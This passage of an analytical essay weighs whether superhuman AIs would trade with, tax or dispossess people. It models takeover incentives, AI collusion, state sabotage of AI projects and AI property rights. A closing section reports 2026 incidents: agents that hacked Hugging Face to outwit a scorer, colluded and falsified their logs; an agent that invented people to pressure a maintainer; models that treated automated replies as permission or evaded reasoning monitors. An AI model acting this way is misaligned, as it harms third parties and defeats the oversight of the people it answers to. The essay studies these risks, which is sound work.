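If the AI has no rivals, people cannot leave it for another. But stealing from them now would still reduce the AI's own future income, because people who have lost everything produce less. Thompson, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's work on predatory governments, calls this stake in human output an "encompassing interest" and expects the AI to tax people as a rational autocrat would. The same condition applies, where T is the yearly tax and s is what the AI could still take each year from people it had already robbed.

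Finally, the AI may have just one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It still can't steal zinc that nobody has produced. If people produce only enough for themselves, an AI that wants more has to pay them in advance and wait. Let E be the value of the trade to the AI, β the fraction of that value that remains after the wait, and I what the AI could get by ignoring people and looking elsewhere. It pays in advance if

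β ≥ I / E

If E is 8 and I is 6, β must be at least 0.75. A less patient AI ignores people, who then have only what they make for themselves.

This protection works only if the AI cannot force people to work. The AI in the model can steal, trade or walk away, but it cannot use threats of violence to make people produce more, as slave owners did. Thompson separately discusses slavery under an AI with an encompassing interest, and says it would give its slaves food, education and healthcare if that raised their output. People could therefore be enslaved without suffering what he counts as catastrophe.

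### How much people lose at each step

Thompson says people do worse with each restraint on the AI that they lose. The AI pays for their zinc while they can punish theft, but once they can't, it takes part of what they produce without giving anything in return.

How much a leading AI takes from people depends on whether they can leave. Suppose people produce 100 when the AI takes nothing, and 1 less for every percentage point of their output it takes. If rivals take 20 per cent and moving is easy, the AI cannot take much more than that. At 20 per cent, people produce 80 and keep 64. If they have nowhere to go, the AI gets the most by taking 50 per cent, so people produce 50 and keep 25. An impatient AI also does more damage when it has no rivals, because its victims can't escape after the first theft.

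Thompson says that people are even worse off when the AI has only one chance, but his model doesn't show that this is always true. In the model, an AI that pays in advance leaves people as well off as lawful trade would.

### Patience and the fear of replacement

Thompson expects a far smarter AI to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers want to train AIs to care only about the near future, to make them less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire if such an AI became powerful anyway, since it would have little reason to leave anything for later.

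But an AI that could last a long time will still be impatient if it expects to lose its position. It might value next year's zinc at 0.99 of this year's, but see an even chance each year that its developer or a rival will replace it. Its effective δ is then 0.99 × 0.5, or 0.495, just low enough for it to steal in the example above.

Thompson adds that an AI without rivals might limit its own power, for example by fixing its tax rate, so that people would invest more. But if nobody could enforce the limit, the commitment problem would return.

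### Would human output stay worth taking?

The condition can hold only if T is greater than s, however patient the AI is. In Thompson's model, s is small because the AI relies on people to produce the zinc. But an AI that seized the mines might be able to run them itself. The table shows how patient the AI must be to hold back as its income after a seizure rises, if S is still 10 and T is 6.

| Yearly income after a seizure (s) | Discount factor needed (δ) |
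|---|---|
| 2 | at least 0.5 |
| 4 | at least 0.67 |
| 5 | at least 0.8 |
| 6 or more | none is high enough |

If robots could get 8 a year from the mines, a more patient AI would gain more by seizing the mines instead of taxing people. With δ at 0.9, taxing is worth 60 and seizing is worth 82. With δ at 0.99, taxing is worth 600 and seizing is worth 802. The longer the AI expects to benefit from the mines, the more it gains by running them better than people would.

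Thompson expects comparative advantage to keep human output valuable. But the AI might still gain more by taking the land and energy that people need than by trading with them, as in the earlier example of programs and invoices.

He briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, but might harm them as a side effect, for example through pollution. People could then pay it to stop, and would be willing to pay more the greater the harm, but it would be hard to find anything to pay it with. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues instead that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy all sentient life that originated on Earth.

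People might also be unable to leave. They can't take a mine or a farm with them, and a rival AI that doesn't want their labour has no reason to admit them. The threat to leave also fails if too few people can do so. Suppose the local AI can take 10 a year from everyone together, or get 6 by skimming, and those who stay produce as much as before. If a quarter of the people leave, it can still take 7.5 a year, which is more than it would get by skimming. Even a very patient AI would hold back only if more than 40 per cent could leave. Even where people can choose freely among AIs, they gain at most the full value of their help, as Mohseni's model showed.

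### Collusion among AIs

Rivalry between AIs protects people only while it lasts. The AIs might instead agree to divide the world among themselves, or merge into a single agent that pursues a combination of their goals.

Barnett replies that AIs would get better at coordinating gradually, so power would also become concentrated gradually, and people could notice the harm and pull back before it became extreme. He expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than people. If AIs later learned to collude perfectly, that would be a problem for our smarter descendants.

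He also doubts that copies of one AI would automatically act as one. Different companies train different models and adapt them to different uses, and each copy might care about what happens to itself. He notes that one party rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the power among countries, companies or individuals, and he tentatively put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years at about 10 per cent. But his comparisons are all among people. Power is much more concentrated among species, which may be a better comparison for AIs far smarter than people. Noticing a danger also doesn't guarantee that people will stop it. Governments have known about climate change for decades and still struggle to limit it.

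A firm that turned to conquest would face every other firm and government. If an AI-run shoe company spent its profits on weapons, its competitors could spend theirs on better shoes and take its customers. Police forces and armies with their own AIs would try to stop it, and other property owners would want them to succeed. This is a good reason to expect a lone rebel to fail, but a much weaker one if the AIs in the shoe company, the police and the army share a goal.

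Suppose ten AIs plot together to seize property worth 100, with an even chance of success, and get nothing if they fail. If each cares only about its own tenth of the property, the plot is worth 5 to it, and a reward of 8 for reporting the others should break up the plot. But if all ten want as many paperclips as possible and don't mind who makes them, the plot is worth 50 to each, and a reward of 8 would not tempt any of them.

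Even AIs that did not collude might be of little help in evaluating one another. Two AIs could agree about everything people can check within three months but disagree about what a new law will do in five years. People could compare the AIs' records, but an AI might have built up a good record to deceive people later.

### A leader that expects to lose its lead

Rivals make a takeover less likely to succeed. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) argued that this also weakens the motive to attempt one. Like Carlsmith, Shulman expected an AI to compare what it would get from cooperating with what it would get from successful or failed aggression, so an AI that could plausibly lose would have more reason to cooperate.

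But rivals that are likely to overtake the leader can also make cooperation less valuable to it. Suppose that a takeover is worth 100 to the leading AI, that failure is worth 0, and that it has a 40 per cent chance of success, so an attempt is worth 40 on average. If the AI can count on a lawful position worth 60, it has no reason to try. But if there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival will soon overtake it and shut it down, its lawful position is worth only 30, and it does better to attempt a takeover now.

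Better treatment of AIs that fall behind could prevent this. If the leader knew it would keep something worth 25 after losing its place, staying peaceful would be worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 25 = 42.5, slightly more than trying to seize power. Shulman suggested building AIs whose demands people could satisfy with few resources. He also suggested that people make credible commitments to narrow the gap between what an AI would get from cooperation and what it would get from successful aggression.

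An AI might also expect to lose its advantage over people soon, because people could use other AIs to work out how to build safer ones. It would then have to act quickly, and surprise would help it more than long negotiations. Barnett considers this a much stronger reason to expect a violent takeover than the others he has heard. He accepts that people and AIs would find it hard to negotiate a large transfer of power in a few years, and he recommends institutions flexible enough to adapt before anyone wants to overthrow them.

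An AI that tries to seize power before it is ready is more likely to fail. A failed attempt would warn people of the danger, as long as it was not itself a disaster.

### Rivals that protect only one another

AIs could also keep one another in check without protecting people. If three equally strong AIs all wanted people's land and one tried to take all of it, the other two would have reason to resist, because it would become stronger than they were. But if each took a third, their relative strength would stay the same, so none would need to object, and people would lose all their land.

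Competition could even leave people worse off than a single AI ruler would. Suppose a polluting factory would earn 5 for the AI that built it, but make people less productive and so reduce the taxes AIs collect from them by 12. An AI that collected all the taxes wouldn't build the factory. If four AIs shared the taxes equally, the builder would lose only 3 in revenue and gain 2 overall. When many AIs have weak claims on the same people, none has much reason to look after those people.

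Rivals can protect people only if at least one strong AI has a reason to defend them. It might care about them, obey someone who does, or profit from their work.

### Sabotage between states

States could try to stop one another from building an AI with such a lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence in which states respond to any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this may happen by default, because states could fear either a rival's strategic advantage or a rival's misaligned AI.

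A state might escalate its sabotage in steps, first covertly interfering with a rival's training runs, then launching open cyberattacks, then bombing data centres, and finally threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such attacks are feasible because large data centres give off too much heat to be easily put underground, most AI companies have lax security, and states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

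The main objection is that states may not know when to attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the proposal lacks a clear threshold that rivals could monitor. Hendrycks has suggested one, the point at which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. But AI research is being automated gradually, so a state could approach this threshold in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Once it crossed the threshold, its rivals might have little time left to act. Even developers find it hard to predict what their next model can do, and foreign spies know less than the developers.

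AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that states would struggle to observe one another's progress reliably. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that, unlike in nuclear deterrence, it would be hard to tell who had attacked, and the victim might not be able to retaliate.

MIRI also expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them. Developers can restore a copy of the model saved before the attack. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that physically damaged centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games that the essay's writer had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it.

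A state might therefore take the risk. If a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, the state gains on average by trying as long as sabotage has less than a 90 per cent chance of stopping it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose in the attack.

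Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they would use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival seems eager to test that limit. They also say that in most forecasts automated research takes months or years to produce a superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly says that China would probably have time to notice and respond at that pace, though an unexpected breakthrough could take it by surprise.

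They also argue that sabotage can be useful even if it fails to stop a project. A state would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and if it ignored repeated warnings, its rivals would learn how determined it was. They hope the delay caused by sabotage would give states time to agree on inspections. That seems a reasonable aim, but if one state expected to win before inspections began, the delay might only make the others more desperate.

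MIRI would prefer to set the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, but the world would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits.

All these threats target the governments and companies that build AI. They would do much less to restrain a misaligned AI that had already copied itself to computers around the world. An AI that expected other states to attack its data centres would have another reason to strike early.

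### Four situations

How a leading AI behaves depends partly on whether it has close rivals and partly on whether anyone can enforce the law against it. A government may be able to restrain an AI that has no rivals, for example while the government can still cut off its electricity. The table's column on likely conduct describes an AI that cares nothing for people. The other columns apply each position's general argument to the four situations, including some that its holders have not discussed directly.

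| Situation | Likely conduct | Barnett and Hanson | Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Kulveit and colleagues | Those who expect people to stay in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rivals, enforceable law | Trades and obeys the law | AIs lawfully grow rich | AIs obey until one pulls ahead or they collude | Firms compete to replace people, who lose influence lawfully | Owners of AIs and hardware take most of the gains |
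| Close rivals, no enforceable law | Skims if people can leave; otherwise may divide their property with other AIs | AIs agree on rules to protect their own property, and people may benefit | AIs respect one another's property and take people's | People lose influence faster because no government restrains the competition | Owners rely on obedient AIs to defend them |
| No close rivals, enforceable law | Obeys while punishment remains credible | The leader does better by trading than by fighting | The leader obeys while it prepares to escape control | The government comes to depend on the leader and less on citizens | The leader's owners grow rich and may attempt a coup |
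| No close rivals, no enforceable law | Taxes people if their work is worth more to it than their resources; otherwise takes the resources | Unlikely to arise, and war would still be wasteful | The leader takes whatever it can use | People depend on institutions that no longer need them | Whoever the AI obeys holds power |

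## Whether property law would still protect people once AIs hold most wealth

AIs that no government could punish might still want to protect their property from one another. If they kept property law for that purpose, people who owned shares or land might be able to live under its protection, even if their work was worth nothing and they could not win a fight against the AIs. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, thinks AIs would protect people's property for this reason.

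### Why AIs might defend what people own

Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property would have a selfish reason to stop other AIs from seizing everything people own, even if they cared nothing for people. An AI with property needs its savings to be safe. It also needs the AIs it employs and buys from to keep working and investing, which they have little reason to do if someone may take the proceeds. If a group of AIs seized everything people owned, every other AI would have to consider that its own property might be taken next.

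Assadi's main example is Alaska, where the property the federal government doesn't own is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would easily win a war if Alaskans resisted. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because if they took it, nobody else would trust that their own property was safe, and the economy would collapse.

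Assadi also cites War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to run Russia without private industry or trade. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview from February 2026, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and urban wages by about two-thirds. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation explains only part of the collapse. The Bolsheviks took property from the people who ran the farms and factories. If AIs took it from people who only collected dividends, production might carry on as before.

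Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have property rights, but their argument depends on AIs wanting to trade with people. Assadi's argument would still apply if AIs had no use for human labour and people lived entirely on their investments.

He adds that these rights would give companies a reason to align their AIs. If AIs could keep their wages, a company would recover its training costs only if its AI chose to hand over some of its pay. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that a company able to build an AI that would do this could presumably make it do anything else the company wanted, so property rights would hardly matter. Assadi replied that the first AIs will probably be easy to align, but later ones may drift away from human values, and people would then need property law to protect them.

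A simple model shows how much fear it would take to deter AIs. Suppose every asset pays 5 per cent a year, and people own a fraction *h* of all wealth. If AIs seize it, they own everything, but each AI then faces a yearly risk of *f* per cent that someone will seize its property too. An asset worth 100 when it was safe is now worth only 500/(5 + f). AIs as a group gain from the seizure only if

f < 5 × h / (1 − h)

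| People's share of wealth (h) | AIs' gain if they feel safe afterwards | Yearly risk that cancels the gain (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 100 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 11 per cent | 0.56 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.05 per cent |

So the less people own, the smaller the risk needed to deter AIs from taking it. If people own only 1 per cent, a seizure leaves AIs worse off if it creates a yearly risk of more than 1 in 2,000 that an AI's property will be taken. But if AIs were certain that nobody would ever take property from an AI, *f* would be zero, and they would gain by seizing even the smallest human fortune.

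### The farmer and the hen

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to have that certainty. On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, they point out that if you saw a man take eggs from a hen in his barn, you would not think he was a thief, and you would still lend him your tools. AIs could likewise strictly respect one another's property while taking ours. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs would much prefer this to pretending that far slower and less intelligent beings owned most of Earth.

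AIs might also judge one another without knowing their past conduct. One AI could inspect another's mind, or the two could jointly design a third to carry out their agreement. People could not join such a deal, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. Assadi doubts that these methods would work perfectly, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and one party could hide a back door in the jointly designed AI. If AIs still judged one another partly by past conduct, they would have some reason to care who had robbed whom.

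Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it, and the human residents must obey. Nobody could predict when or how the mice would lose control, but we can be fairly confident that they would.

Assadi thinks such comparisons mislead because hens and mice, like deer, cannot bargain. Filan replied that AIs might do business in ways that people could not understand either. Assadi answered that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand how Amazon works, but Amazon does not take his property, and he only has to understand his own deals. This is a good answer to the claim that unequal owners cannot live under one law, but Amazon has to obey a government stronger than itself, and the AIs in question would not have to.

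Filan then suggested that pigs understand, in some sense, that they don't want to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi said that animals kill too, so people who kill pigs aren't breaking a rule that both share. He added that most people have never considered that a stronger species might one day judge them by how they treated pigs, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. But people who work on AI risk have considered it, and Filan had the impression that most of them still eat meat.

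### Where AIs could draw the line

Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. AIs could safely abandon it only if they all expected a different rule to replace it, such as "only AIs can own things". How easily they could agree on that rule depends on how their property is mixed with ours.

If AIs kept their own property records, they could easily take people's property, because they could cancel every title in the human land registry without affecting any AI's property. With a single registry, AIs would depend on the same records and courts as people. But a shared registry would also help AIs find human property if it recorded which owners were human. In 1917 the United States set up the Alien Property Custodian to seize enemy property, including German-owned shares in American companies, while Americans kept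 their shares in the same companies.

Mixed ownership has a similar weakness. Suppose a woman owns land worth $1 million, an AI bank has lent her $800,000 against it, and an AI company rents it for a data centre. If AIs cancelled her title, the bank would lose its security and the company might lose its lease, but AIs could instead take her $200,000 stake and leave the loan and the lease in place. Mixed ownership would protect her better if her stake passed through so many funds and companies that nobody could tell it belonged to a person, but she would then find it hard to check what the managers were doing with her money.

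Assadi's argument relies most on AIs being unequal in ability. Suppose type A AIs are somewhat more capable than people, type B more capable than A, and type C the most capable. If B and C rob people for no longer doing useful work, A may fear being robbed next. Filan objected that the AIs could agree to spare anyone who still worked. Assadi replied that A will also become obsolete one day, and will then have savings but no job, just like people.

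Even AIs that never expected to become obsolete might hold back from a seizure, because weaker AIs could respond by striking or demanding higher wages. Filan suggested that if the strongest AIs did 60 per cent of the work, they might prefer to destroy the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured hardware. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could wreck the hardware first. He also expects small models to remain the cheapest way to do simple jobs, so the victors would have to replace the AIs they had destroyed.

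People could also draw the line between themselves and AIs by denying all AIs rights, which would give very different AIs the same grievance. Assadi cites Haiti, which became independent after a slave revolt. In 1804 its first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained.

One seizure might also set off others. Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of taking something from people, and that once one had done so, the rest would have less reason not to. With 200 independent AIs, the chance that at least one would take something is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, though he thought AIs might police one another to protect the system. He told AXRP that the risk of something like human extinction or slavery would be roughly 5 to 10 per cent if governments followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they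 didn't. Most of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that outgrows everyone else so quickly that it doesn't need property law.

### Losing property by law

If AIs could change property law, they could dispossess people without breaking it. In lawful dispossession, those with power rewrite the rules so that other people's property passes to them or loses its value. For example, the other states could amend the Constitution to take everything Alaskans own. Less obvious changes might frighten other owners much less.

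A tax law could be enough to impoverish people. In the farmland example, a tax on land rent gave each person $20,000 a year, just enough to pay for the land that fed them. If there were 1,000 AIs for every person and the AIs received equal shares too, each person would get about $20. The law would treat everyone alike, but people with no other income would starve. Or a legislature could tax wealth at 7 per cent a year and exempt owners who work. People who didn't work, earned 5 per cent a year on their investments and spent 3 per cent of their wealth each year would then lose half of it about every 14 years.

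Governments can also force owners to sell. In the United States this power is called eminent domain, and the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let New London, Connecticut, take people's homes for a private development that the city hoped would bring jobs and tax revenue. An AI company could make the same argument for almost any land it wanted. The former owners would still be fairly compensated if the land were valued honestly.

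A legislature could also weaken people's property rights by changing the rules for shareholders. In many countries, a shareholder who acquires about 90 per cent of a company can force the rest to sell, and a legislature could lower that threshold. It could also let only owners who passed a competence test vote their shares. These changes would be much harder to make if people still controlled the legislature. Beren Millidge, who wrote *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects people's political power to outlast their economic power, and thinks the welfare state may give them some of what AIs produce.

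Under Assadi's argument, AIs would have a reason to oppose taxes that might one day fall on them, but much less reason to oppose rules that take a little wealth at a time or that they expect to affect only people. Assadi himself describes property rights in the Nordic countries as extremely secure, although taxes there are high.

Japan's land reform after the Second World War is evidence that a government can dispossess a whole class of passive owners without ruining the economy. From 1946 the government made landlords sell most of the farmland they rented out, for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, and resold it to the tenants. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half before the reform to about a tenth by 1950. The economy then grew extremely fast for two decades. Like people in Assadi's future, the landlords had lived on property that others worked.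 But Japan was under American occupation, so other owners could see the reform as a one-off.

### The decline of the landed aristocracy

Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of Europe's wealth and controlled its politics. They owned the capital that factories and railways needed, but they still lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Millidge thinks people could lose theirs in the same way, even if they owned everything at the start of an AI economy and nobody stole from them.

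Millidge argues that human investors would struggle to judge what an AI's business was worth, so AIs would keep some of the gains and reinvest them. Landlords had a similar problem with industrialists. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge a rent that left the tenant little more than he needed to live. But he had no idea what a steelworks on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the profit and could use it to build another steelworks.

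Existing owners keep their share of wealth only if they capture all the growth. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, those who already own capital get half the new wealth and newcomers get the rest. The original owners' share falls by a quarter with each doubling, and after 16 doublings it is 1 per cent. But their wealth grows by half each time, so after those 16 doublings they are about 650 times as rich as when they started.

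In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett emphasises that many aristocrats stayed rich because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense, and that some invested in industry themselves. Millidge largely agrees, and thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person today than a powerful lord several hundred years ago. They disagree about whether people should share power with AIs in the same way. Millidge wants to prevent AIs from copying and supporting themselves independently of people, whereas Barnett thinks sharing control of the future with AIs may be no worse than aristocrats sharing it with everyone else.

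The historical record is less reassuring than Barnett suggests. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, but others pointed out that this average includes only families that kept their status. One of them cited an estimate that eighteenth-century Europe had 3 to 4 million nobles, about 2 per cent of its population, and doubted that a similar share of Europeans live on land rents today. The French and Russian aristocracies lost much of their property in revolutions.

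British aristocrats lost their land more gently, partly through new laws. Parliament introduced an estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8 per cent, and had raised it to 40 per cent by 1919. In 1911 the House of Lords, where the aristocracy sat, lost its power to block tax bills. In Ireland, under an act of 1903, the government lent tenants money to buy their farms and paid landlords a 12 per cent bonus for selling. These measures fit the definition of lawful dispossession, but many of the families that lost land still lived well.

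People might do worse than these families did. Aristocrats were as capable as the industrialists who overtook them, so they could join company boards or marry into the new fortunes. Industrialists also had no use for the aristocrats' share of food and air. But people might do better, because industrialists worked for themselves, while AIs might work for their owners. One commenter compared aligned AIs to an industrial revolution in which many of the industrialists and workers were devoted to making the aristocrats richer.

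### How indigenous peoples lost their land

Assadi argues that even conquerors seldom take everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands through British rule in India, until 1948. He treats Tasmania as the clearest exception. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years before Europeans arrived, and its people had no central government that could negotiate for them. In the nineteenth century, settlers killed many of them and moved most of the survivors to a penal settlement, where the population collapsed. Assadi thinks people's position would differ from the Tasmanians' because people and AIs would have shared a legal system from the start.

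The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi because they adopted much of their neighbours' system, including modern farming and a government much like the American one. President Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native Americans to farm this way, which needed perhaps a tenth of the land, and give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but President Andrew Jackson still would not protect the Cherokees from settlers. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without their government's authority, signed a treaty giving up the nation's land east of the Mississippi for $5 million. In 1838 the army began forcing out those who had stayed, and thousands died.

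The law also weakened Native Americans' position as sellers. In 1823 the Supreme Court refused to recognise private purchases of land from tribes, so in practice tribes could sell only to the government, which faced no rival bidders. From 1887, Congress divided many reservations into plots for families and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres when this policy began to about 48 million when it ended in 1934.

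Assadi thinks Jackson's policy was irrational, because other tribes learned not to trust the United States and fought harder. But only other Native Americans took the policy as a warning, as the hen comparison would predict. White landowners did not conclude that the government would take their land next. Assadi also accepts that Jefferson's plan was economically rational, though not necessarily just. If AIs reasoned as Jefferson did, they could take most of what people own and leave property law intact for themselves.

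People would start from a stronger position than the Cherokees, who had to rely on courts and a Congress that settlers controlled. People wrote the laws that AIs would inherit, and AIs would get their first shares and land through contracts with people. An AI that denied people could ever own property would therefore cast doubt on its own titles. But AIs could avoid this by accepting every past sale and changing the law only for the future. American settlers' titles to land that their government had bought from tribes likewise stayed secure after the government stopped honouring its treaties.

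## What the conduct of present AI systems shows

Today's AIs offer some early evidence on whether AIs respect limits when breaking them would help, and on how readily people give them authority. Some can already work for days without supervision, and in 2026 several broke rules that stood in the way of a task. Others ran shops and hired staff with their owners' permission. But today's AIs are not far smarter than people and own nothing, so none could take over the world or live off its investments.

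### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to extract a secret code from a program by using one specified flaw, which is impossible for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs.

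*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart then found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AIs for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI control.

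Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without using the specified flaws. But they thought an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes.

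The agents collected passwords and gained access to other people's computers because both seemed useful for the task, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But the agents wanted these only to pass a test, so the attack is weak evidence that AIs would seek lasting power. It is stronger evidence against Thorstad's view that AIs are much less likely to go wrong if they understand human morality. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, and joined it anyway.

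The attack is weaker evidence of how AIs with property would behave. An agent with an impossible task will fail if it follows the rules. If failure is the worst that can happen, it loses nothing by breaking them, so even a 1 per cent chance of success is worth taking unless the agent objects to the means. An AI with savings and a steady income would have more to lose by breaking the rules.

These agents cooperated easily, although Barnett doubts that copies of one AI would automatically act together. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack took part. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. This cooperation may partly reflect their training, since OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The agents also had conflicts, and began signing their messages after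 some impersonated others.

The agents developed rules for sharing tools, including ways to mark who owned something and to ask others to stop. So they respected one another's claims to some extent while they broke into a company's servers. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect AIs to respect one another's property and take ours. The comparison is limited because the agents' arrangements were temporary and they were working on a joint project.

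Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records they studied. When the agents explained why, they always said they meant to fool the scorer and never mentioned fooling people. This is very different from the long deception in Bostrom's treacherous turn, although the ability to falsify records would also help an AI planning such a deception.

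People could still stop these agents. Many shut down at the same time on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Deceiving people to finish a task

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not authorized. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

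In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI says the instructions named some systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the behaviour.

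Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone. AISI had not forbidden deception either, because it was not sure that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. The agents' conduct is discouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain AIs by training them to dislike lying. It would be more discouraging if AISI knew that the agents had understood they were dealing with real people, but its evidence on that is mixed.

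The figures are also a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In addition, ordinary users don't get these models with the filters off.

### Do newer models behave better?

AISI then built a simulation to see whether GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, would do similar things. The simulation involved no real people or systems, and the filters were off again. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra was much more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to complete a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.5, an older model, never completed one.

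OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the security company Socket quotes an OpenAI result in which Sol often went beyond the target it had permission to attack, while Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions or get round controls in realistic workplace tests.

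| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed a simulated supply-chain attack | 6.3 per cent of runs | 29.2 per cent of runs |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48 per cent | 0 per cent |

Both results can be right, because the tests measure different behaviour in different settings. A more capable model may also succeed in attacks that a weaker one would attempt but fail to complete. A single score for "staying within limits" would therefore mean little, since a model with a perfect score on one test could still do badly on another.

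In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. It still occasionally attacked other systems after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Asking first is an improvement, but it protects people only if the AI doesn't treat a vague answer as approval.

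AISI considers the main weakness of its result to be that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour in response. Its conduct could have looked worse than it would be in reality if it thought nobody could get hurt, or better if it thought someone was judging it. OpenAI's safety report on a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blog thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

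Suppose a model breaks no rules in 100 tests. If it treats every test as real, its true rate of rule-breaking is probably below 3 per cent. But if it recognised 90 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other ten are informative, and ten clean results are consistent with a rate as high as 26 per cent. Even a clean record in tests the model took to be real would cover only the kinds of temptation it had faced, and no present model has had a realistic chance to take over.

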